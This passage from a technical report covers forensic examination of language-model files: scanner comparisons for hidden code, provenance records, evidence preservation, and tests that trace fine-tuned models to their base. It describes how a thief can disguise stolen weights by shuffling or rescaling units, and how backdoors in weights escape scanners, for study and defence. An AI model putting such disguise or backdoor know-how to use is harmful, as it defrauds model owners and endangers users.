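#### Comparison with existing scanners

For the comparison, the researchers used 334 models from the collection PickleBall's developers had assembled. They relabelled 21 of the malicious models as harmless because their hidden code could not damage the machine. Eighteen of these did little more than print a message. The table gives the results with both sets of labels.

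| Tool | False alarms, new labels (275 harmless) | Misses, new labels (59 malicious) | False alarms, original labels (254 harmless) | Misses, original labels (80 malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| ModelScan | 35 | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 17 | 1 | 38 |
| PickleBall | 73 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Fickling | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

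RE-MOAT's perfect score depends on the new labels, because the 21 relabelled models are exactly the ones it did not flag. The relabelling is reasonable for a tool meant to stop damage to the machine, but a forensic examiner might want to know about a file with a hidden message, because the message is evidence that somebody inserted code. The high count for PyTorch's weights-only mode is also a little unfair, because that mode is meant to reject files that contain more than weights.

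### Using static and dynamic scans together

Ali and Case's results support using both kinds of scan. They ran ModelShield on 145,000 models from three sites and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One was presented as a language model that needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weight file was only 10.2 kB. ModelScan caught 29 per cent of the 41, PickleScan 56 per cent, Fickling 80 per cent and ModelAudit 93 per cent. The list of 41 came from ModelShield, so the comparison excludes any malicious models that ModelShield missed.

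In the more informative 10,000-model test, ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models that the static scanners had found. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their hidden code could run. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it, and ModelShield raises an alarm only if a harmful action follows.

The two teams got very different results for Fickling. Ali and Case used nearly the same collection as Digregorio and colleagues, but found that Fickling caught only 2 of 84 malicious files and flagged all 252 harmless ones. They say it could not read PyTorch's archive format. The teams used different versions of Fickling and may have run it differently, so neither result is a reliable measure of its general accuracy. Their results for ModelScan are much closer.

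Static scans are also faster. In Ali and Case's tests, Fickling typically took 0.06 seconds per model and ModelScan 2.3 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for ModelShield. An organisation could scan every file statically and reserve dynamic scans for riskier ones. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a checkpoint that works in a similar way in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. It would allow, quarantine or block each model before anyone used it, but they had not yet tested it.

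### Harmful weights in a clean file

A model file with no hidden code may still have harmful behaviour in its weights, such as a backdoor. The model computes harmful answers with the same kind of arithmetic as any other answer, so its system calls can look normal. RE-MOAT and ModelShield both check for harm to the machine running the model, and Digregorio and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on the model's predictions. Tan and colleagues warn that integrity checks and static analysis cannot rule out a backdoor in the weights.

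## Recording who made, changed and held a model

Scanning cannot rule out a backdoor in the weights, so an examiner may need to find out who had the chance to plant one, which requires records. People use "chain of custody" for two kinds of record. A production record covers how developers made and changed the model, including the data, the training run, each fine-tune and each transfer, and it helps explain how the model came to behave as it does. An evidential record begins when somebody investigates an incident. It lists what the investigators seized, who has handled it since and what they did to it, which helps show that the model being examined is the one involved in the incident.

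### Build attestations

A build attestation is a signed statement about how someone made an artifact. CoSAI distinguishes three claims that a signer can make about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim gives a fact about the model, such as its score on a test.

The signature doesn't make any of these claims true, but if one proves false, users know which signer to stop trusting.

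Developers can write these claims in a format called in-toto. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists files and their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, defines a predicate for builds, which records the build system, the build type, the settings and the hashes of the inputs. For a fine-tune, the inputs would be the base model, the training data and the training code. At its higher levels, SLSA requires the build system to generate and sign the record, so that a single developer can't easily forge it.

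The records form a chain because each one includes the hash of the model before it. An examiner can follow the hashes from the deployed file back to the base model. CoSAI recommends a new signature every time someone retrains, fine-tunes, distils or quantises a model, and a second attestation at publication, which would reveal any change since the end of training.

The tools did not yet support all of these recommendations when CoSAI made them in September 2025. The OpenSSF signing library that CoSAI recommends could sign file hashes, but support for signed provenance claims was still planned. CoSAI also overstates the legal benefits when it says that signing makes developers immune to claims of negligence. A complete record could just as easily help a claimant prove that a developer used data it knew to be unsafe.

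### AI bills of materials

An attestation usually covers one step in making a model, while a software bill of materials lists everything in a finished product. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to that list. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main file formats for bills of materials, support both kinds.

In May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in the other G7 countries published guidance on what an AI bill of materials should contain. The guidance (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) groups the contents into seven clusters: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for a model should include its producer, version, training methods, licence, hash and lineage. The entry for a dataset should include its hash, its origin and the methods used to collect, clean and label the data. These elements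 add to the general ones for all software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July.

Whoever compiles the bill signs it, and that person may not be the model's producer. Someone compiling a bill without access to the model file should enter its hash as "unknown". A bill can therefore have a valid signature and leave out the facts an examiner most needs.

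The guidance has other gaps for forensic use. It includes lineage in a general description of the model but does not list the parent model's hash there. If the bill of materials gives only the parent's name, the examiner may not know which release the developer used. The model hash can cover the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", so two people could follow the guidance and hash different things. The guidance also has no element for the system prompt or the sampling settings.

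The working group wants organisations to connect the bill of materials to tools that look for known vulnerabilities, and does not claim that the bill is enough by itself. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' bulletin *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the guidance is voluntary, but parallel duties under the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect.

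### One model from release to deployment

Suppose a developer releases a base model and a software company fine-tunes it to summarise medical notes. A hobbyist merges the fine-tuned model with one that is good at French, and a volunteer quantises the merged model. A clinic then installs the quantised copy. The table shows what each of them should record and where the record is likely to have gaps.

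| Step | Record to add | Likely break |
|---|---|---|
| Base release | File hashes, training code, dataset hashes and the system that ran the training | The developer keeps the training data secret |
| Fine-tuning | New file hashes, the base model's hash, the fine-tuning data's hash and the settings | The company gives the base model's name but not its hash |
| Merging | Hashes of both parents, the formula and the proportions | One of the parents has no record |
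| Quantisation | The merged model's hash, the recipe, the calibration data and the computing environment | The volunteer doesn't record the environment |
| Deployment | The hash of the loaded file, the serving software's version, the system prompt and the sampling settings | The clinic changes the prompt or updates the software without recording it |

The evidence is strongest for the break at quantisation, because Liu and Tsai surveyed popular quantised models and found no record of the environment. The other breaks are plausible, but it is less clear how often they happen.

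Later signatures can't fill a gap in the earlier record. If the French model has no record, half of the model's ancestry will be unknown even if the hobbyist, the volunteer and the clinic all sign their own work correctly. CoSAI expects such gaps to be common because organisations differ in how much they record, and it advises users to design systems that can fall back on partial verification. An examiner has to infer the missing half from the weights or outputs.

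If the clinic found that a certain phrase made the model give dangerous advice, an examiner with a complete chain of records could obtain each ancestor by its hash and try the phrase on all of them. If the fine-tuned model gave the dangerous advice and the base model did not, the examiner would look first at the fine-tuning company's data. The test is not conclusive, because merging or quantisation can bring out behaviour that was dormant in an earlier version.

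### Why repeating the training rarely settles the matter

Investigators can check a provenance claim by repeating the process and comparing hashes, but repeating a training run usually produces a different hash, even if the developer was honest.

One reason is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the answer. In the 16-bit fp16 format, the representable numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, and

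(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

In the first sum, the computer rounds 2,049 back down to 2,048 each time. Training involves a huge number of additions, which the software splits among many processors. The order of the additions can depend on which processor finishes first, the type of chip and the software version. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny early difference can grow over thousands of steps. The second run may produce a model that is just as good, but its hash will be completely different.

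Developers can reduce the variation by fixing the random seed, which controls the starting weights and the order of the examples, and by setting the software to add numbers in a fixed order. These settings often slow training, and they generally work only on the same hardware with the same software. The checker would also need the training data and enough money to repeat the run.

Merging and quantisation are much easier to check than training because they are shorter calculations on finished weights. Liu and Tsai could exactly rebuild most of the quantised models they tried once they had the full recipe. A merge should also be repeatable if the person merging the models records the formula, the software and the numerical precision.

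A user who relies on an attestation about training has to trust whoever signed it. If the company's build system signs automatically, that means trusting the company and the people who administer the system. Outsiders can still check parts of the record by comparing the hash of a public dataset with the one in the attestation, or by rerunning a test whose score the developer reported. CoSAI suggests that third parties could publish their own signed claims about a model, so users would not have to rely only on its developer.

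### Preserving a model as evidence

Once an incident is under investigation, the priority is to keep the evidence unchanged. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 covers identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. The American guide NIST SP 800-86 covers forensic techniques in incident response. Both are older than today's language models, but their principles also apply to these models.

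In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) captured a computer's memory while a model was running, because prompts and settings held there may never be written to the disk. He then made a bit-by-bit copy of the disk, computed SHA-256 hashes of the copies and checked them throughout the analysis. A custody log recorded who handled the evidence, what they did and when it changed hands.

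An investigator who seizes only the weights will probably be unable to reconstruct what happened. The following items all matter:

| Item | What to preserve | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Every file, with its own hash, and a note of which adapters were in use | An adapter can change behaviour while the main weights still match the published ones |
| Configuration, tokenizer and chat template | The exact files that the software loaded | The template can add instructions that the user never saw |
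| System prompt | The full text at the time and any earlier versions | The operator may have edited it after the incident |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, other limits on token choice and the random seed | The same weights can give different answers |
| Serving software | Version, launch options and hardware | An update can change how the software handles the prompt |
| Logs | Requests, replies, tool calls and model-loading times | They may be the only record of the original output |
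| File-system state | Files the model could read or change, with their timestamps | They show what information the model had and what it altered |

Investigators should test a copy of the model. Starting the model on the original machine could add entries to the machine's logs or overwrite recoverable deleted files. Investigators should also isolate the test machine, because loading an untrusted model can run hidden code.

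A customer of a remote service usually can't copy the provider's disk or memory. The customer can save its own requests and replies, with the times and the advertised model version, and ask the provider to preserve other evidence. It should ask quickly, since the provider may delete logs or replace the model as part of normal business.

### What local model programs leave behind

People can also run models on their own computers, where no provider keeps a log. Murtuza installed each of three programs for doing this (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp) on clean virtual machines running Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux. He then entered ten scripted prompts, shut the machine down normally and searched the disk.

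LM Studio left the most evidence. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and their replies, with timestamps and the model's name, from ordinary text files. With Ollama he recovered every prompt typed at the command line, but the history file did not contain the replies or any prompts sent by other programs. With llama.cpp, the system's command history preserved the prompt if it was part of the command that started the program. If the user started the program first and then typed the prompt, Murtuza recovered nothing from the disk, and a memory capture might be the only way to get it.

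These perfect scores show where each program writes its records, but they give little indication of how much would survive weeks of use or a deliberate attempt to destroy evidence. Murtuza assumed a suspect who did not use full-disk encryption or file shredding.

The programs also leave evidence about the model itself. Ollama keeps a manifest with the SHA-256 hash of each part of a downloaded model, so an investigator can identify the exact version. LM Studio stores models in folders named after the publisher and repository, which can reveal a model's origin even if the user renamed the file. LM Studio may also keep text extracted from documents that the user discussed with the model, even after the user has deleted the originals.

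The information at the start of a GGUF file is not enough to identify a model precisely, although Murtuza suggests it is. This information includes the architecture, number of parameters, level of quantisation and tokenizer's vocabulary, but a base model and its fine-tune can share all of these. The file's hash is much better evidence of identity.

LM Studio's saved conversations contain what the user typed, but the model receives that text after the chat template has rearranged it. An investigator who read only the saved conversations would therefore miss an instruction planted in the template. LM Studio can display the text as the model receives it in a live log, but it saves that log only if the user asks it to.

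Investigators should confirm the file locations on the version they have seized, because the paper is inconsistent. It gives LM Studio's version as 0.3.24 but lists an installer with 0.2.22 in its name, and its main text and summary table give different locations for the document cache. Many people use llama.cpp for ordinary technical reasons, which weakens Murtuza's suggestion that choosing it may show that a suspect was trying to avoid leaving traces.

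### Models as evidence in court

Rule-makers have so far concentrated on AI output offered as proof, such as a face-recognition match, and their recent proposals don't specifically address seized model files. In an American federal court, a party offering such a file would probably rely on the ordinary rules, which require enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. Hashes and a custody log would help provide that evidence. An examiner who gave an opinion on the model would also have to meet Rule 702, which requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods.

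The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that the existing evidence rules are mostly adequate for AI output but leave a gap when no expert testifies, according to an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

A proposed federal Rule 707 would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to machine-generated output. After public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output. A draft note to the rule suggests that courts consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the other side and independent evaluators can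 get access to the system. A good production record and a properly preserved model would help to establish these things. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a party could still rely on validation studies that show a low error rate.

The committee did not recommend adopting the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) recounts that expert panellists at a committee meeting in October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

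Ontario is closer to adopting rules. Its Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts behind AI-generated evidence in civil cases, according to The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The proposal was awaiting approval from the province's attorney general in November 2026. A party that used a closed commercial model might struggle to disclose the training methods, because only the provider would have the full production record.

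## Tracing a fine-tuned model to its base model

When records of a model's ancestry are missing or disputed, an examiner can compare the model with a suspected ancestor. If she has the weights of both models, she can usually tell with very little doubt whether they are related. Outputs alone give weaker evidence. Showing which of two related models came first is often harder than showing that they are related.

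### Why descent leaves traces

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights. Many different sets of weights would work about equally well, and the set that training reaches depends on the starting point. Two models with the same design and training data can therefore give similar answers but have quite different weights. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and usually changes them only a little.

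Cosine similarity is a simple way to measure how close two models' weights are. It treats two lists of numbers as arrows and gives 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. For two random lists of n numbers, the result is typically within about 1/√n of zero. One row of a weight matrix in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, so the similarity of unrelated rows would typically be within about 0.016 of zero. If fine-tuning adds a random change one-tenth as long as the row, the old and new rows have a similarity of about 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or 0.995. Even a change as long as the row would leave a similarity of about 0.71.

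### The weight-based test

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a test based on this difference. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. They treat everything else about the training as fixed, so two models trained on the same data still count as independent if their starting weights were independent.

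The test compares hidden units, which are small calculators inside the model. A Llama model is a stack of blocks, and each block has a layer with thousands of these units. For an input x, the layer computes

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a fixed function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Each unit has one row of G, one row of U and one column of D. Swapping units 3 and 8 in all three matrices leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the order of the units is arbitrary. If two models were trained independently, unit 3 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 3 of the other than to resemble unit 8. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order.

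The test has five steps:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every row of U in one model and every row of U in the other.

2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Call the partner of unit i π(i).

3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation. For h units,

   r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

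   This gives 1 if every unit pairs with the unit in the same position and is usually near 0 for a random pairing.

4. Calculate the p-value, which is the chance that a random order would give a correlation at least this high. With thousands of units, the program computes t = r√((h − 2)/(1 − r²)) and looks it up in the t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom.

5. Combine the p-values from all L blocks by Fisher's method. The program computes −2 Σ ln p and compares it with the chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom.

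Suppose each model has one layer of five units, and the best pairing matches units 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of one model with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the other. The squared differences between the paired unit numbers add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five units can be arranged in 120 orders, and five of those are at least this close to the original order, so the p-value is 5/120, or 0.042. A pairing with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 would give r = −0.3 and a p-value of 0.74, which is no evidence of a relationship.

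Combining layers strengthens the evidence quickly. Two layers with p-values of 0.042 each have a combined p-value of 0.013, and 32 such layers would have a combined p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The p-values are valid if at least one of the models was trained with a method that treats all unit positions alike, as the usual methods do. A developer who trained her own model this way can therefore rely on a low p-value without trusting the maker of the suspect model.

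#### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the Llama 7B design. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the software to represent normally. One of the related models was Llemma, which was made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected.

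The test also correctly found no relationship between two models trained from different random weights on the same data, shuffled differently. This held at all four stages of training tested, the last after only 18 billion tokens. Commercial models are trained on far more, but the result supports the claim that shared data does not cause false alarms.

Raw distance between weights is a worse guide, because earlier researchers had found that related models were sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues solved this by shuffling one model's units 99 times and measuring its distance from the other model each time. If the original order gives the smallest distance, the p-value is 1 in 100, and a smaller p-value would require more shuffles. The test correctly separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones.

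### Disguised models

Someone who fine-tunes a stolen model can shuffle its units afterwards. The model will work exactly as before, but its units will no longer be in the same order as the parent's, so the test above will not detect the match. A thief could also double every number in U and halve every number in D, which leaves the output unchanged. This defeats a comparison of raw distances but does not affect cosine similarity. More complex disguises rotate the weight matrices or rescale the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing between blocks in a suitable range.

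Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for disguised models. It runs text through both models and pairs their units twice, once by the values that G produces and once by the values that U produces. It then compares the two pairings and ignores the original order. A thief who shuffles the rows of G has to shuffle the rows of U in the same way to keep the model working, so the two pairings should still agree. In a shuffled five-unit copy, for example, both might come out as 4, 1, 5, 2, 3.

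This test worked against all six kinds of disguise that Zhu and colleagues describe. It also worked when they replaced the 32 layers of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, one at a time with new layers trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The result for the replaced layer was never above about 10⁻²⁶.

The second test has no mathematical guarantee, because nobody can list every possible disguise. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its results behaved like proper p-values. For the two models trained on the same data, one of the four results was 0.027, which could easily be chance but would count as a false alarm at the common 5 per cent threshold.

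### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026, the networking company Cisco released *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool for tracing models. According to its documentation, the tool can compare two models directly or check one model against fingerprints of about 150 base models. It calculates eight signals, five of them from the weights. The last column of the table is inferred from Cisco's description of each calculation.

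| Signal | What the kit compares | Effect of a disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata family identification | Architecture details in the configuration files | A thief can edit the files |
| Tokenizer features | The tokenizer's type, size and rules | Replacing the tokenizer changes it |
| Vocabulary overlap | The share of tokens that both models have | Replacing the tokenizer changes it |
| Embedding anchor similarity | How similar selected tokens' vectors are to one another within each model | Survives reordering and rotation |
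| Embedding norm distribution | The spread of the lengths of the token vectors | Survives reordering and rotation |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The weights of the normalisation layers | Reordering or rescaling can weaken it |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer | Survives reordering, but uneven rescaling changes it |
| Weight-value cosine | Weights in corresponding layers | Reordering can destroy it if the kit compares individual values |

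For the last signal, Cisco's announcement says the kit compares weight values directly, but the documentation says it compares a statistical summary of each layer. A summary would be less affected by reordering but also less distinctive.

The kit combines the five weight signals into an identity score between 0 and 1. It reports the tokenizer signals but leaves them out of the decision, because unrelated models often share a tokenizer. For example, StableLM and Pythia both use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer.

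A serious weakness of the kit is that it can report a match without using the weights. If the configuration files match closely enough, it takes its score from them and reports a "Confirmed Match". Cisco itself says that a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied the weights or trained them independently. The two models that Zhu and colleagues trained from different random weights had the same architecture, so the kit would probably report a confirmed match for them. An examiner should therefore look at the identity score separately.

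#### Measured accuracy

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives an accuracy of 96.4 per cent, with 98.1 per cent precision (the share of reported matches that were real) and 94.6 per cent recall (the share of related pairs found). These figures imply that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair.

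Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. Such changes could explain the failures to recognise related models, but they don't obviously explain a match between unrelated models.

The accuracy figures are probably optimistic. Cisco tested its own tool, apparently on the same 111-pair benchmark it used to weight the tool's signals. Its list of difficult cases includes quantised, merged and distilled models but no deliberately disguised ones. At a rate of one false match in 56, checking an unrelated model against 150 base models would produce two or three false matches, although the tool reduces this number by skipping models of very different sizes.

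### Traces under a new publisher's name

In August 2026, Cisco and VAIL, another company with a fingerprinting tool, published *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some of these models started from the weights of Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and others started from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own weights.

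For each Nemotron model, Cisco and VAIL found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco checked the 15 nearest models by its weight-based identity score. VAIL checked the 100 nearest by a behavioural fingerprint, which it calculates from the token scores a model outputs for fixed inputs.

| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of nearest models, Cisco | Qwen share of nearest models, VAIL |
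|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts. When the researchers shuffled the results among the groups at random, an ordering this strong almost never appeared (p = 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL). This is good evidence that further training and a new name do not erase all traces of a model's origin.

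The study is much less useful for tracing an individual model. On average, only about three of the 15 nearest neighbours of a Qwen-based Nemotron model were Qwen models, compared with just under two expected by chance. Some of the other neighbours may also have been Qwen-based Nemotron models, which the count would not include. Many of the models came from the same series, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests.

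Cisco emphasises that the two methods were developed independently, but staff from both companies wrote the study, so each company was helping to evaluate its own tool. Chang and colleagues say that similarity can justify further investigation but cannot prove descent by itself.

### Lineage through knowledge evolution

A match between two models' weights does not by itself show whether one is the other's parent or grandparent. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to tell the two apart by testing whether the child's remaining knowledge and the knowledge altered by fine-tuning add up to the parent's knowledge.

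They begin by constructing an artificial model with the weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

where θ_P is the suspected parent's weights, θ_C is the suspected child's, and θ₀ is the set of weights from which the parent itself started. The artificial model is meant to capture what fine-tuning changed. All three models then respond to the same inputs. For language models, these are 50 prompts from each of six datasets, and each model answers every prompt five times.

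A small neural network, trained on known family relationships, turns each model's answers into a vector. It combines the child's vector with the artificial model's and measures the cosine similarity between the result and the parent's vector. In one family of image classifiers, the typical scores were:

| Relationship | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Parent | 0.83–0.88 |
| Grandparent | 0.54–0.57 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.39–0.45 |
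| Unrelated | 0.00–0.20 |

For language models, the method detected 97 per cent of true relationships in a Llama family and 99 per cent in a Qwen family, with false-alarm rates of 2 and 1 per cent. In the Llama family, a randomly chosen direct parent would also score higher than a randomly chosen other candidate about 98 per cent of the time.

These results are promising, but the Llama and Qwen families contained only 27 and 51 derived models. The method also needs both models' weights, the parent's starting weights (θ₀) and known model families for training. Shang and colleagues did not have Llama's starting weights, so they used the published Llama model as θ₀ and tested whether later models came from particular fine-tunes of it. Their mathematical argument largely assumes that unrelated models cannot satisfy the knowledge equation, so the measured error rates are better evidence. The unit-matching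 test of Zhu and colleagues tests only whether two models are related, but it needs less information and gives an exact p-value.

Pruning, which removes some of the weights, makes the method less reliable. The method still worked almost perfectly on image classifiers when the researchers pruned 10 per cent of the weights before fine-tuning. Heavier pruning reduced detection much more for language models than for classifiers, but removing half the weights also badly damaged the language models.

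### Testing lineage from outputs alone

Output similarity alone is a poor test of lineage. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2, had next-token probabilities further from Llama 2's than two independently trained models did.

A better test compares the suspected pair with unrelated models. Nikolic and colleagues count how often the suspected parent and child predict the same next token across many prompts. They then do the same for the parent and models known to be unrelated to it. If the suspected child agrees with the parent significantly more often than the unrelated models do, they conclude that the pair is related. On collections totalling over 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships they identified were real, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the real relationships. The largest models tested had only 4 billion parameters, and the result depends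 on choosing suitable unrelated models.

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the training data instead of a comparison group. Models tend to memorise text better if it appears late in training. If Alice shuffled her data at random before training, the probabilities that an independent model gives to her texts should not correlate with their order, even if that model was trained on the same data. A correlation is therefore strong evidence that the suspect descends from her training run. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or smaller for all but six of more than 40 fine-tunes. The test needs a record of the training order, which usually only the base model's developer has, and a way to estimate the suspect's token probabilities.

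### The harder case of distillation

If a distilled student model inherits none of its teacher's weights, the weight-based test should classify the two models as independent. That result is correct under the test's definition but doesn't help a developer who suspects copying. Cisco's definition of provenance includes formal distillation but excludes models that learned from text another model generated. Examiners therefore need to state which relationship they are testing for.

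Some distilled models start from part of their teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues' test for disguised models linked DistilGPT2 to its teacher, GPT-2, with a result of about 10⁻⁶³. Such an extreme result suggests that DistilGPT2 inherited weights from GPT-2, since learning from outputs alone would not reproduce the matching units.

Shang and colleagues tried to detect distillation by reversing it. They trained a new model, with the suspected parent's architecture and starting weights, to imitate the student, then ran their lineage test on the new model. The original image classifier was 89.9 per cent accurate. The method detected 76 per cent of cases when the student was 65.4 per cent accurate, but only 36 per cent when the student was 48.6 per cent accurate. Shang and colleagues overstate the 76 per cent result by calling it almost perfect. They also give no false-alarm rate for this procedure,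 which matters because using the suspected parent's starting weights might make an unrelated model look related.

Comparing both weights and behaviour may help show whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. In the Nemotron study, the models built on NVIDIA's own weights were not unusually similar to Qwen in their weights, but their behaviour was somewhat closer to Qwen's than expected. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which would explain the pattern. Chang and colleagues caution that differences between the two catalogues or methods could also explain it.

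### Which model came first

A low p-value in the weight-based test shows that two models are related, but they could be parent and child or two fine-tunes of the same base. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish these cases.

Adding a third model to the comparison can help show how the models are related. Suppose the weights of models A and B are 3 apart, those of B and C are 4 apart, and those of A and C are 5 apart. Unrelated changes to billions of weights are almost at right angles, so their lengths should combine as in Pythagoras's theorem. Since 3² + 4² = 5², B probably lies between A and C in the family tree. The order of descent could still be A to B to C or C to B to A, or A and C could both descend from B. The calculation is less reliable if the fine-tunes used similar data, because their changes may point in similar directions.

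Pruning can leave clearer evidence of which model was derived from the other. Zhu and colleagues matched all 28 blocks of Llama 3.2 3B to blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. The larger model's unmatched blocks were 11, 17, 23 and 29, which are evenly spaced. In the first block, the smaller model's 8,192 units matched units scattered among the larger model's 14,336. The more natural explanation is that blocks and units were removed from the larger model, although someone could in principle have added them to the smaller one. Meta has confirmed that it pruned the larger model.

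The training-order test can also show which model came from the other. If the suspect model already existed when Alice shuffled her data, it could not have learned her order. A correlation with that order therefore suggests that the suspect came from Alice's model and not the other way round.

In most other cases, examiners have to rely on dates and records. Chang and colleagues took the direction of descent in the Nemotron study entirely from published documentation. A signed and dated record of a file shows that the model existed by that date, but a publication date is weaker evidence because a developer may train a model long before releasing it.

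### Two disputed models

#### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made its Pangu Pro MoE model by expanding Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and continuing to train it. For each layer of both models, the group measured how widely the weights varied in the attention matrices, which control how the model relates tokens to one another. The two models' patterns across layers had a correlation of 0.927.

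Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this, saying that it had not built the model by further training another company's model and that its developers had followed the licence terms for the open-source code they used. A reply from the Pangu side also objected that the same calculation gave high correlations between other models that nobody suspected of copying.

The objection is strong because HonestAGI's method reduced millions of weights to one number per layer, much like the layer energy profile in Cisco's kit. Models with similar designs and training methods may produce similar curves, so a correlation of 0.927 means little without the correlations between many unrelated models for comparison. Huawei had released Pangu's weights, so examiners could have made a more detailed comparison, such as matching individual units.

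Someone claiming to work on Pangu later made further allegations of copying in an anonymous letter, but the letter was not a verifiable record of how the model was trained. Neither the forensic evidence nor the public statements settled the dispute.

#### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi 2.5

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without saying which base model it had used. A user soon noticed an internal model name that referred to Kimi, a model family made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then acknowledged that it had started from an open model, and said about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model had gone into the base. Moonshot said Cursor's use was authorised through a commercial partnership. Cisco and Help Net Security describe Composer 2 as partly built on Kimi 2.5.

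Disclosure settled this case. The model name gave users a reason to ask, but they could not tell from it how much of Kimi remained in Composer 2 or whether Cursor had permission to use Kimi. Cursor had not released Composer 2's weights, so outsiders could not have run a weight-based test.

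## Finding what a modification changed inside the model

After confirming that a model descends from a known base, an examiner still has to find out what the changes do. For example, a publisher may say it fine-tuned an open model for customer service. The two models' hashes differ, as expected, and a lineage test confirms the parent. Neither result shows whether the publisher also trained the model to recommend its own products or to leak passwords when a certain phrase appears.

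An investigator could question the original and modified models and compare their answers, but might never ask about the right subject. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would capture every change, but for a 7-billion-parameter model it could produce 7 billion small numbers that mean little individually. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to condense the difference into a form people can understand, using the models' weights, activations or learned features.

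### Comparing weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the main directions in the difference between two models. Their method, WeightWatch, needs both sets of weights but none of the fine-tuning data. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, the program takes the two matrices whose outputs feed directly into the model's activations. It subtracts the base model's version of each from the fine-tuned version, which gives a difference matrix, ΔW.

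2. It breaks ΔW into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

   ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

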